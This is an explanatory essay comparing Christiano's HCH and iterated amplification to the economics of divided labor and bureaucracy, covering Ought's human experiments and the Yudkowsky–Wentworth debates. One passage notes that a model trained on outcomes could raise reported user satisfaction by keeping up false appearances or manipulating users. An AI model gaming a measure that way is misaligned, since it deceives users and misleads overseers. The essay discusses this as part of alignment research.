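# Division of labor and bureaucracy as analogies for factored cognition and HCH

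## How economists and organization theorists explained divided work

Factored cognition means solving a thinking task by splitting it into many small subtasks, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed building a capable and trustworthy AI this way, from a tree of people (or models that imitate people) who each think briefly and hand subquestions to others. The tree is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Because it has workers, ranks and messages, people who wanted to know whether it could succeed turned to what economists and sociologists had written about factories and offices.

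### Pins and logarithms

Explanations of divided work usually start with the pin workshop in Adam Smith's *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith estimated that a workman with no training in the trade could hardly make one pin in a day, and certainly not twenty. The trade had split into about eighteen operations, with one man drawing out the wire, another straightening it and a third cutting it. Smith had seen a small shop where ten men, some of them doing two or three operations, together made more than 48,000 pins a day, or over 4,800 each, which is at least 240 times what an untrained man could make alone.

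The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets practiced men against a novice, though Smith would have answered that dividing the work is what gave the men their practice. He attributed the gain to dexterity, the time saved by not switching tasks, and the machines people invent when their whole attention rests on one operation. As evidence for dexterity, he reported that a blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, while boys who had never done any other work made more than 2,300. His example of invention was a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine, and who tied a string from the valve to another moving part so that he could go and play.

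All of this depends on repetition, which requires enough customers to buy the output. Smith therefore argued that the extent of the market limits the division of labor. A nailer in the Scottish Highlands could make 300,000 nails in a year but could not sell even one day's output there in that time, so nobody there worked only as a nailer.

In Book V of The Wealth of Nations, Smith warned that the division of labor he had praised in the pin factory could harm workers. A man who spends his life on a few simple operations has no need to use his understanding, so he loses the habit and becomes "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature" to be. Smith wanted the state to pay for schooling as a remedy. This damage to the worker doesn't affect the pins, but it would presumably affect the product if the product were a judgment.

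Charles Babbage, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), identified a gain from dividing labor that Smith had missed. If one man makes the whole pin, the employer must hire somebody skilled enough for the hardest step and pay him a skilled wage for the easy steps too. If the steps are divided among workers, the employer can buy exactly as much skill as each step needs. In a chapter headed *On the Division of Mental Labour*, Babbage claimed that the same saving applies to thinking, and he supported the claim with an example.

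In the 1790s the French government ordered Gaspard de Prony, an engineer, to produce logarithmic and trigonometric tables on a scale nobody had attempted. De Prony came across Smith's chapter on the division of labor in a bookshop and decided to manufacture logarithms the way other people manufactured pins. He set up a workshop with three tiers. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight competent calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers and laid out the sheets. Sixty to eighty people at the bottom filled in the sheets, using only addition and subtraction. Most of them knew no more arithmetic than that, and Babbage reports that they made fewer mistakes than their better-educated colleagues.

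The job split so cleanly because of a mathematical technique called the method of differences. Take the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7, 9, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2. Anyone given the numbers 1, 3 and 2 can keep producing squares by addition, without knowing what a square is. For every polynomial, the gaps become constant after enough rounds, and over a short stretch a polynomial follows a logarithm closely enough for a printed table. So everything a worker at the bottom needed fitted on one sheet, and nothing that worker found could change what the next worker ought to do. The middle tier could also check a sheet without redoing it, for instance by confirming that the last line of one stretch agreed with the separately computed start of the next.

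De Prony's project is a real, large-scale example of divided thinking. But the creative part was finding the formulas and seeing that the rest could be calculated using differences, and de Prony gave that part to a handful of the best mathematicians in France rather than dividing it among eighty people. Babbage was interested in the bottom tier, whose work was by then so mechanical that he proposed building a machine to do it.

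### Offices and their rules

A rulebook guides the work of an office roughly as the ruled sheet guided de Prony's calculators. In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as an organization that works through ranks, fixed duties and written rules, and later writers start from his description. Robert Merton's *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) summarizes it. Duties belong to the office, not to the person who holds it. People get their posts through impersonal tests of competence, such as examinations. General rules cover whole classes of cases, so a superior need not issue new instructions for each case, and the official's task is largely to decide which class a case falls under.

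Weber thought bureaucracy was technically superior to every earlier form of organization, much as machine production is to production by hand. Merton, an American sociologist, asked how it affects the people who work in it. An office works only if its staff respond reliably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly. Officials then come to treat following the rules as the goal, even though the rules were meant to serve another purpose. No one notices this in ordinary cases, but when a case arises that no one imagined when the rule was written, the same strictness that made the office efficient leads to absurd results.

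Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The US Department of Labor held that Balchen could not become a citizen because he had not lived in the country for five years without a break. He had been away on Byrd's expedition, serving under the American flag. No official in this story is selfish or lazy. The problem arose because one person wrote the rule and another had to apply it to a particular case, so the example matters for any scheme that relies on written instructions to well-meaning people.

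### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, who studied public administration before he helped found artificial intelligence, explained organizations as a way to get around the limits of individual reasoning. He developed this account from the 1940s onward and restated it in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996). People have limited knowledge, attention and computing power, so they stop searching when they find an option that is good enough, whereas economists had tended to assume a chooser who knows every option and computes the best one. Simon called choice under such limits bounded rationality. An organization gives each member a problem small enough for one person to handle, and settles most of the surrounding questions elsewhere.

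That works only if the problem can be divided into pieces of that size. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that complex things often can be, and explained why with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Both make watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by the telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a bigger one, and joins ten of the bigger ones into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the small piece he is working on.

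Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added. Tempus finishes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 small, ten medium, one final), but each attempt at an assembly succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to assemble a watch.

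The estimate is about twice too high, though this does not affect the argument. Getting k parts in a row without an interruption takes (1/0.99ᵏ − 1)/0.01 placements on average. For Tempus, with k = 1,000, that is about 2.3 million. For Hora, it is about 10.6 per assembly, or some 1,170 for the watch. The ratio is therefore close to 2,000. Simon's shortcut counts five parts for each of Hora's attempts, the number lost in an interrupted one, although most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten.

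Building from stable parts takes some extra work. Hora makes 1,110 placements per watch, 11% more than the 1,000 Tempus would make if he were never interrupted. By the same arithmetic, Tempus would be faster if the phone rang less than about once in 5,000 parts. When interruptions are common, though, modularity saves far more work than it adds.

Simon applied the idea to problem solving, using the example of a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the average falls to 500. The click corresponds to the stable subassembly because it lets the burglar confirm that one piece is right before the others are in place. If a problem offers no such signal, people who share the work can only divide up the blind search.

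Simon calls systems that can be divided in this way nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. His example is a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the temperatures all start out different, each room evens out within a few hours, but the whole building takes days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, which one thermometer per room is enough to measure.

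A nearly decomposable organization can run on short reports. A head office that knows the overall state of each department loses little by not knowing the details. Simon thought most organizations and most natural systems were like this, because systems built from stable parts are the ones that had time to evolve. But he said that only a tiny fraction of all the systems one could write down are nearly decomposable. The systems around us often are, but this is an empirical observation and doesn't guarantee that the next hard question someone wants to split up will be.

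### What gets lost between ranks

In the 1960s, several economists studied what happens to reports as they pass through an organization. Gordon Tullock, who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, compared a government department to the children's game of telephone. In a passage that Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson quote in an Econlib essay, he argued that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. Anthony Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, put more of the blame on officials' motives. In his account, officials care about their careers and favored policies, so they slant what they pass up and reinterpret what comes down. As a result, the people at the top of a tall hierarchy get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

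Oliver Williamson's 1967 version is the simplest because it doesn't assume bad motives. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reprints much of his argument. Williamson began from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or a drawing along a line, each working from the previous person's copy. Names and numbers seldom lasted more than a few steps. After eighteen copies, a drawing of an owl had become a recognizable cat. The people in the chain were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

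Williamson supposed that a fraction *a* of a superior's intention gets through each handoff between ranks, and that later ranks never correct earlier errors. After *n* handoffs, aⁿ of the intention survives. If *a* is 0.9, a hierarchy of seven ranks, which has six handoffs, preserves about 53%. He added that this loss would occur even if every subordinate wanted exactly what the boss wanted. Differing aims make it worse. People on AI forums later argued about whether well-meaning copies would still fail like a bureaucracy, and on Williamson's account good intentions would not prevent this particular failure.

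The 48% left after seven handoffs is less bad than it sounds if the organization's output can be added together. When each manager handles *s* subordinates, another rank multiplies the workforce by *s* and the useful output by *a* times *s*. With ten subordinates each and *a* at 0.9, every extra rank still multiplies useful output by nine. But the labor needed per unit of useful work rises by about 11% per rank, and slightly more than doubles over seven handoffs. Williamson used this to explain why firms stop growing at some size, not why they produce nonsense. An organization whose product is one correct answer is in a worse position, because half an answer may be worth nothing.

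The weak point is the assumption that errors are never repaired. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could hold errors in check, so that a firm might grow without limit and lose no efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that no copy can be more faithful than its original. That reply seems too quick, because a receiver who has two independent copies of a message, or who can test it against the facts, can often restore what one messenger lost. Downs had already noticed organizations doing this. He considered duplicate channels and ways around the middle ranks necessary, though they look wasteful, because they let the people at the top see how much distortion the official channel adds. So aⁿ describes a chain with no checks. How close a real organization comes to it depends on how much it spends on checking and whether its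 messages can be checked.

### Teams and experts

Economists of organization usually look for the source of problems in conflicting interests, such as those between employees and owners. Two models leave out these conflicts entirely, and there is still much to explain without them.

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory over the 1950s and 1960s and presented it in a 1972 book. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Because they share interests, members don't need incentives to cooperate. The problem is to find the decision rules that maximize the team's average payoff, given the information each member has, and then to determine whether a better flow of information would be worth its cost.

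A small example shows what the answer turns on. Two managers choose d₁ and d₂, and the firm earns

2x₁d₁ + 2x₂d₂ − d₁² − d₂² + 2b·d₁d₂

where x₁ and x₂ are local conditions, independent of each other, with average zero and variance v. The number *b*, between −1 and 1, measures how much each decision matters to the other. If each manager sees only the local condition, the best either can do is to set the decision equal to it, and the firm earns 2v on average. If both see everything, it earns 2v/(1 − b²). When *b* is zero, talking is worth nothing at all. At 0.5 it adds a third. At 0.9 the informed pair earns more than five times as much as the silent one, although the silent pair is just as loyal and just as clever. This is Simon's near-decomposability with a price on it: people can work apart at little cost when their decisions barely touch, and at ruinous cost when they are tightly bound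 together.

In *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, Arrow and Radner (1979) studied a resource manager who divides a fixed stock among many production processes, each with its own manager and subject to its own random circumstances. They compared a team in which everyone has full information with one in which only the resource manager does and each local manager knows only their own process. When there are many processes and their circumstances are independent, the random variations roughly cancel, so the overall scarcity of the resource becomes predictable. Local managers can then do nearly as well without information about the other processes. This result depends on averaging, so it does not extend to problems whose parts each matter in their own particular way.

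In the later model, which Luis Garicano published in 2000, knowledge is the scarce resource. *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) surveys the research that grew out of this model. Workers meet common and rare problems, and learning to solve each kind takes time. It would be wasteful for every worker to learn the rare ones, so workers learn the common ones and pass the problems they can't solve up to a specialist, who may pass them up again. If workers can solve 80% of their problems, and a specialist takes a fifth as long to hear and answer a question as a worker spends on each problem, then each worker takes up 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of a specialist's time, and one specialist can serve 25 workers. When asking takes less time, it is more efficient for workers to learn less and ask more. When learning takes less time, workers learn more and pass fewer questions up.

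The pyramid looks like Weber's, but its ranks exist to save the experts' time for the cases that need it. A hard case goes up whole until it reaches someone who can solve it, whereas Smith's division of labor splits the work into parts. The arrangement works only if workers can tell when they can't solve a case and somebody at the top knows the answer. A tree made of copies of one person, all equally able, would have no such expert to send the hard cases to.

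Some evidence suggests that real hierarchies work this way. In *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, Garicano and Hubbard used confidential 1992 census records on thousands of American law offices. They found that in larger markets, lawyers specialized more by field, a larger share of them worked in hierarchies, and each partner had more associates. We would expect this pattern if the role of partners is to spread scarce expertise over many cases.

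## Christiano's tree of consultations and Ought's trials with people, 2016 to 2020

Christiano described his tree of identical people in a January 2016 blog post, which he later reposted as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety.

### Hugh and his copies

Christiano imagined a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question as Hugh himself would if he had the machine to help him. Using it is like asking a copy of Hugh, who can ask another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought this was the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

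A commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked where the consulting stops. If every Hugh passes the question on unchanged, nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh should answer what he can and split the rest. Given a conjecture to prove, Hugh might see that three lemmas would be enough and ask for each one separately. The copy who gets the first lemma might need three smaller ones, and eventually some copy gets a statement he can prove without help. Copies in different branches can't see each other's work, so they might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

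The definition works only if each copy passes on smaller questions than the one it received. If each copy only repeats the next copy's answer, the definition is satisfied whether they all say "yes" or all say "no". Christiano agreed that such cases have more than one solution and that ruling out the bad ones would take some work.

In this plain version, a copy answers once and disappears, and the question has to contain everything he needs. Christiano later proposed strong HCH, in which copies can hold longer exchanges and pass references to one another. The nonprofit Ought, which later tested these ideas on people, explains how this works in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A question can contain a pointer, a short label for something too big to send, such as a book. The copy who receives the label can open it and read a page, or pass it on unopened. Copies get labels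 too, so Hugh can go back to the one who estimated a cost and ask what he assumed about wages.

With pointers, people following simple instructions could carry out any computation that a computer can. A large enough tree of this kind could therefore run the right procedure for a problem, and if it fails, the reason is that nobody in it, working on one short task, could find that procedure.

### A tree of 121 people

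*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) discusses comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Hugh could ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what might go wrong with each. The copy asked about usefulness could then ask which passengers each design serves badly, how many people will ride, and how often the trains will be late.

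Suppose every copy above the bottom level asks three subquestions and there are four levels below the top. The tree then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 people. At ten minutes each, they do about 20 hours of work. Two-thirds of them are on the bottom level, looking up things like the delays on a comparable line. If each copy sends out all three questions at once, no chain is more than five people long, so the answer is ready within 50 minutes.

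This differs from one person thinking for 20 hours. Someone who spends three days on a transit plan remembers on Wednesday what they read on Monday, whereas each copy starts with no memory of earlier work. If each copy spends four of its ten minutes reading the question and writing up the answer, the tree does only about 12 hours of thinking. Mistakes are a bigger worry. If each copy is right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, the whole tree is right only about 30% of the time (0.99¹²¹). A careful Hugh would catch some bad answers, or ask the same thing twice, so the real figure should be higher. But checking also takes time, and Ought notes that a growing tree would need to become more reliable as well as more capable.

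A commenter, cousin_it, asked what Christiano would expect from a tree with ten levels, in which each person asks ten questions and works for a day. Such a tree would need 1.1 billion people and about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could go "from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers, though he said most people weren't so optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for somebody inside the tree. This is the right question, because a copy who needs calculus has to use it without having had time to learn it.

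### Training a model to replace the tree

Since a billion copies of Hugh don't exist, Christiano's iterated amplification approximates them with a machine-learning model. It needs only one Hugh and a few helpers at a time.

At first the model is untrained, so Hugh answers easy questions himself and the model learns to imitate his answers. In the amplification step, Hugh takes a harder question, splits it, gives the pieces to several copies of the model, and combines their answers. Hugh and his helpers should do a little better than the model alone. In the distillation step, the model trains on the combined answers until it can produce them directly, without Hugh or the splitting. Hugh then repeats the process with copies of the improved model as his helpers.

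Each round adds a level to the tree. With three helpers and perfect imitation, the model stands in for one person after the first round, then 4, 13, 40 and 121 people after the next four. Hugh never has to manage more than three assistants. Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate how Hugh splits questions and combines answers, so they needed him for only a small share of the questions.

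The finished model doesn't have to reason as a tree. Although its training data come from divided work, it may learn to treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage because solving pieces separately is often much less efficient. The comparison with organizations therefore applies most directly to the process that trains the model. If that process produces bad answers, the model learns to produce them too.

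This trouble is warranted because training on outcomes can go wrong. The true outcome of a transit design takes a decade to appear, so a developer would probably reward the model for something quicker to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. A capable model could raise reported satisfaction by keeping up false appearances or manipulating users. A model that imitates Hugh and his helpers isn't rewarded for raising such a measure. It learns what makes a good answer from how Hugh weighs cost against convenience. Imitation alone would limit the model to Hugh's level, so amplification is meant to take it further while keeping each step something Hugh would do.

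How much this improves safety depends on how the model is trained. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would use the amplified Hugh to score answers, and then train the model to get high scores. The model would then again be trained to increase a number, although the amplified Hugh would be better informed than a customer survey.

Their own experiments were small. In one task, the model was given a fixed shuffle of 64 items and had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions. The question of where an item is after 32 shuffles splits into two: where it is after 16, and where an item in that position goes after 16 more. A short program did the splitting in place of Hugh. On five tasks like this, the model learned almost as quickly as one that had seen the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, whereas ordinary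 training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

This shows that the training loop can work when a good decomposition is already available. The shuffles split as cleanly as de Prony's logarithms did, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a summary for a wider audience, has a more realistic example. To defend a network of servers and routers, a person might ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks could interact. The question about interactions is awkward because whoever gets it needs to know a lot about the answers to the other two.

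### How the tree differs from a firm

Christiano and colleagues defend their main assumption by pointing to organizations, which often outperform any one of their members. They think copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees, because the copies have no careers or rival preferences to manage and can work one after another when a job can't be done in parallel. The group doesn't have to be efficient, since the model can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one.

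But several of the reasons firms gain from divided work don't apply to HCH. Smith's pin makers became fast by repeating one operation, while a copy of Hugh who estimates the cost of a tunnel has never done it before and won't do it again. Training gives the model something like practice, but HCH itself has none. Babbage's saving is also lost, because the copy who adds up a column of figures is as skilled as the one who plans the study. Any gain has to come from the amount of thinking and how well the work is split. Kennaway doubted that even this was much of a gain, since on his reading the machine could only give Hugh the answer he would have reached alone, sooner. But the gain would be large if Hugh got the answer in an afternoon instead of three million years.

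Questions also move in the opposite direction from those in Garicano's firm, where workers send hard cases up to an expert. In HCH, the hard question starts at the top, and easier ones go down to people who know exactly as much as the person asking. If Hugh has never heard that tunnels flood, neither have his copies, so they have to learn it from documents or work it out themselves.

The person at the top also has the hardest job, because a bad first split of the problem wastes all the work below it. De Prony gave this job to some of the best mathematicians in France. Hugh has ten minutes, though he can use some of that time to ask copies of himself how to approach the problem, and those copies can ask further copies.

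A firm usually has a few people who have worked there long enough to notice when the whole project is going wrong. Ought's taxonomy describes a possible failure of the tree in which every copy acts sensibly on what he sees, but none sees the whole. It suggests letting a copy call up a record of the entire tree and ask questions about it. But other copies would have to study that record in short tasks, so the tree might already need to be good at large problems before the record could help it improve.

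### Mosaic and Relay

Ought set out to learn how well people could do this kind of work, using different people in place of copies. In its web application, Mosaic, a participant saw a single workspace containing a question and any answers that had come back, and could reply or ask subquestions, which went to other participants.

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour Mosaic sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In six of the sessions, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. All but the last session had time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they tried.

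Some of the problems were common ones in office management. Ought had planned for a human manager to decide who worked on what, found this harder than expected, and wrote software to do it. Participants couldn't settle whether someone with time left should use it or return it. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters for each.

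Ought also decided it wanted a mostly fixed group of people who could become expert at splitting questions. This is the dexterity Smith described, and HCH can have this part of it, because every copy of Hugh starts out practiced if Hugh practices before anyone copies him. A session with people who are still learning therefore probably understates what a well-trained Hugh could do.

Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more time and practice. It also thought the sessions probably hadn't reached the central difficulty of the problem.

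Relay, which Ben Goldhaber ran for Ought from September to November 2018, arranged people in a chain instead of a tree. Programmers worked on math and programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then left, and the next person took over. The 103 volunteers worked for about 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they started.

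That sounds worse than it is, because 48 hours over 40 problems is only 72 minutes each, including everyone's time to catch up. Ought estimated that one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. It also pointed out that some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so it was hard to tell which failures came from dividing the work. Ought didn't rigorously compare Relay with solo programmers, and concluded only that Relay with inexperienced players was probably less efficient. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, later drew a much more pessimistic lesson from Relay.

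The individual chains are more informative than the total. The longest had 41 players, who made real progress on a problem about numbers whose neighboring digits differ by one, but a bug in one line of their code was still there when the last player finished. Together they had nearly seven hours, but each had only ten minutes, which was not long enough to understand the whole program and find the mistake. This resembles Williamson's chain of command, in which later ranks never repair earlier errors, except that code can be tested. Ought thought that writing tests for the pieces was one of the strategies that helped.

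One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the full ten minutes reading it. The player made the most progress when someone earlier had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a programmer can do without knowing what the test is for. People often needed several turns to learn that the most useful thing they could do was set up the work for the next person.

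### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019 Ought began asking people with little context to check an expert's work instead of producing an answer themselves. Checking is closer to what a developer needs for training a model, and it is often easier.

Ought published the main results in January 2020. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, using subclaims and short quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step in its argument passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments and based its main analysis on 49 arguments.

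Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, correctly identifying 20 of 51 claims as true or false. The table shows how judges did when they also had evidence. In the middle column the quotations support the claim directly, and in the last column they support subclaims, which in turn support the claim.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
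| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each column, and looked for rules that let few false claims through. That is why accuracy reaches 55% even with the bare claim. Evidence appears to have raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points. The extra layer of subclaims raised it from 33 correct verdicts out of 51 to 34 out of 49, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two differ significantly. This is disappointing for anyone interested in HCH, because the idea is that deeper trees should do better.

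The judges also disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended heavily on whose estimate Ought used. The best rule for the deeper arguments was to take roughly the most doubtful judge's estimate for each step and accept the step if that estimate was above 23%. When Ought used the median judge and a 75% cutoff instead, accuracy fell to 55%.

One error involved the false claim that a film is about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers but meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, because it mentions that one of them has finished college and gives other hints. No 200-character quotation could show this as well. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer can spend a paragraph making it clear that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence.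 In Simon's terms, the meaning of these passages isn't "nearly decomposable", at least not into pieces that small.

Ought listed further reasons for caution. Its own employees wrote the claims, the person who wrote a claim usually knew what kind of argument would suit it, and some judges saw more than one step of the same argument. The arguments had only one to five steps, so they are weak evidence of how a tree of 121 people would perform, and no evidence of how a tree of a billion would. Ought concluded that the method could catch some bad arguments but was brittle, and hoped that larger trees would do better.

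Ought didn't go on to build them with people. It ended this line of experiments around the start of 2020 and began work on Elicit, a tool that uses language models, at first to help forecasters and later to find and summarize research papers. Ought also released a software library and tutorial for factored cognition with language models. It then spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, after a three-person board that included Christiano decided to sell the new company the intellectual property (Ought 2023). Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding and said that more than 200,000 researchers used the product each month.

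The software kept part of the original idea. Ought's staff explained that a program could find out whether a medical trial was double-blind by asking a model whether each paragraph of the paper mentions a placebo. A programmer can work out that split once and use it on thousands of papers, whereas Hugh would have to find a new split for every question.

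## Whether hard problems can be cut into small pieces

Ought stopped its trials before they reached the central difficulty, so people have mostly used other evidence to argue about large trees. The argument goes back to 2018, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described his doubts about Christiano's plan and Christiano replied point by point.

### What a day of learning adds up to

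Yudkowsky imagined copies who each work for one day and then disappear, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and clever enough to understand algebra by evening. He asked how a tree of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without computing the full table of them. He chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone to design the method from the metaphor. Designing it requires understanding calculus, which no copy lives long enough to learn.

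The tree might still produce the method, since with pointers it can carry out any computation. Yudkowsky saw this as the problem, because if the copies were running a powerful AI that none of them understood, their good intentions would have no effect on what it did. He compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer, and called the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese.

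Christiano agreed that well-meaning copies could end up running a harmful program, which would put the plan back where it started, and that amplification can't do better than letting one person think for as long as they like. But he expected people, even working in short stretches, to reach good enough answers eventually. He thought the real disagreement was about "the decomposability of cognitive work", and he wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. They couldn't test Yudkowsky's own example, inventing new algorithms, because it was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

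Yudkowsky conceded that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good work. Longer shifts would therefore answer much of his objection, but Christiano limited each shift to a day because a model needs many examples to learn from, and nobody could collect enough of them if each took a person a month.

### Scarce interfaces

John Wentworth's objections came from working in and around companies that were trying to grow. In 2021 he argued that good interfaces are scarce, where an interface is the boundary between two subtasks and whatever has to cross it. He said that people can use a neat split somebody has already found but are bad at finding new ones, and that anyone who could find them reliably would make a great deal of money. Firms have therefore had a strong incentive to learn how, but they mostly haven't learned.

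Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work on teams inventing hardware, doubted that 100 people with a tenth of the time each could replace a team of ten. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their understandings of the job largely overlap. He often sketched algorithms, read laser and chip specifications, and pinned down what the customer wanted, though he wasn't the best person for any of these tasks. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was a different algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem went away once somebody noticed that the team had slightly misunderstood the customer's requirements. In Simon's terms, the device was not "nearly decomposable", and the team found out where the parts interacted only as it went along.

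Wentworth treated Relay, Ought's chain of programmers, as confirmation. A participant had told him that people spent their turns catching up on the shared document and repeating work, until somebody (usually the same person) ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle. Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's write-up, but Ought described turns that did build on earlier ones. There are also smaller differences. He thought turns lasted about five minutes, though he wasn't sure, while Ought gave people ten. He also remembered hearing in summer 2019 that the experiment was coming up, but Relay had ended months earlier. Relay's participants were beginners, so their results are also weak evidence about what practiced people could do with longer turns.

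Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was more hopeful than Wentworth, predicted before anyone played that Relay would struggle. For one puzzle, he expected ten-minute turns to slow the work more than fiftyfold, turning about five hours of one person's work into 250 hours, or 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute problem would go much better. Because he had been hopeful despite expecting Relay to struggle, its failure gave him little reason to change his mind.

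His hope rested partly on how easily copies can learn to work together. A firm that adopts an elaborate procedure for splitting and checking work has to teach it to every employee, while a developer who uses one model for every position has to teach it only once. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the plan depends on such procedures, they should be at the center of the proposals, and somebody should be testing them on people now.

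Wentworth was less impressed by Shah's point about scale. If each agent asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate an organization of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, about 10³⁰. Thirty-three rounds already exceed the number of people alive. Shah thought an organization that large could use strategies unavailable to any human one. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any plan by supposing the trend reverses at some enormous size. Shah then granted that scale helps only if a group of short-lived copies does at least slightly better than one copy alone. He believed it would, because small teams of people often beat individuals. Wentworth also expected a small team of his own copies to do far better than he could, though mainly because the team wouldn't use many of the copies.

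### Experts nobody can judge

Wentworth also claimed that someone who doesn't know a field often can't tell real expertise from prestigious fakery, which makes it hard to judge the answers to delegated questions. He gave the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, the lawyer knows the law, and both mean well, but Wentworth expected the contract to be worse than one written by an owner who was also a lawyer. He said he had seen the same thing with product designers and programmers.

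Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, thought this showed only that HCH would be wasteful. The ideal tree has unlimited labor, so it could devote more than 99% of its effort to catching mistakes. As in science, many teams could try different approaches, criticize each other, and fail more often than they succeed. A cautious Hugh who still wasn't sure could say so, which is better than giving a wrong answer. Collman thought the objection was more serious for the models a developer would actually train, because it would be impractical to use such elaborate structures at every step of iterated amplification.

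Wentworth replied that some of this labor can't be delegated, however much of it there is. If Hugh can't tell a good answer from a bad one, he probably can't tell which of his critics is right either, or which judge of critics to trust. He also has to know to ask for criticism and what to do with it. Wentworth noticed that whenever he raised a problem, he was told the people in the tree would handle it, and he wanted a full list of what they were supposed to handle. Collman said that nobody could write that list, and that this was the reason for putting people in the tree.

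Wentworth's regress stops wherever Hugh can check something for himself. Most patients can't judge a surgical technique, but they can find out how many of a surgeon's patients recovered. A tree whose members only think and read offers fewer such checks than a hospital, but Hugh can still redo arithmetic and look up quotations.

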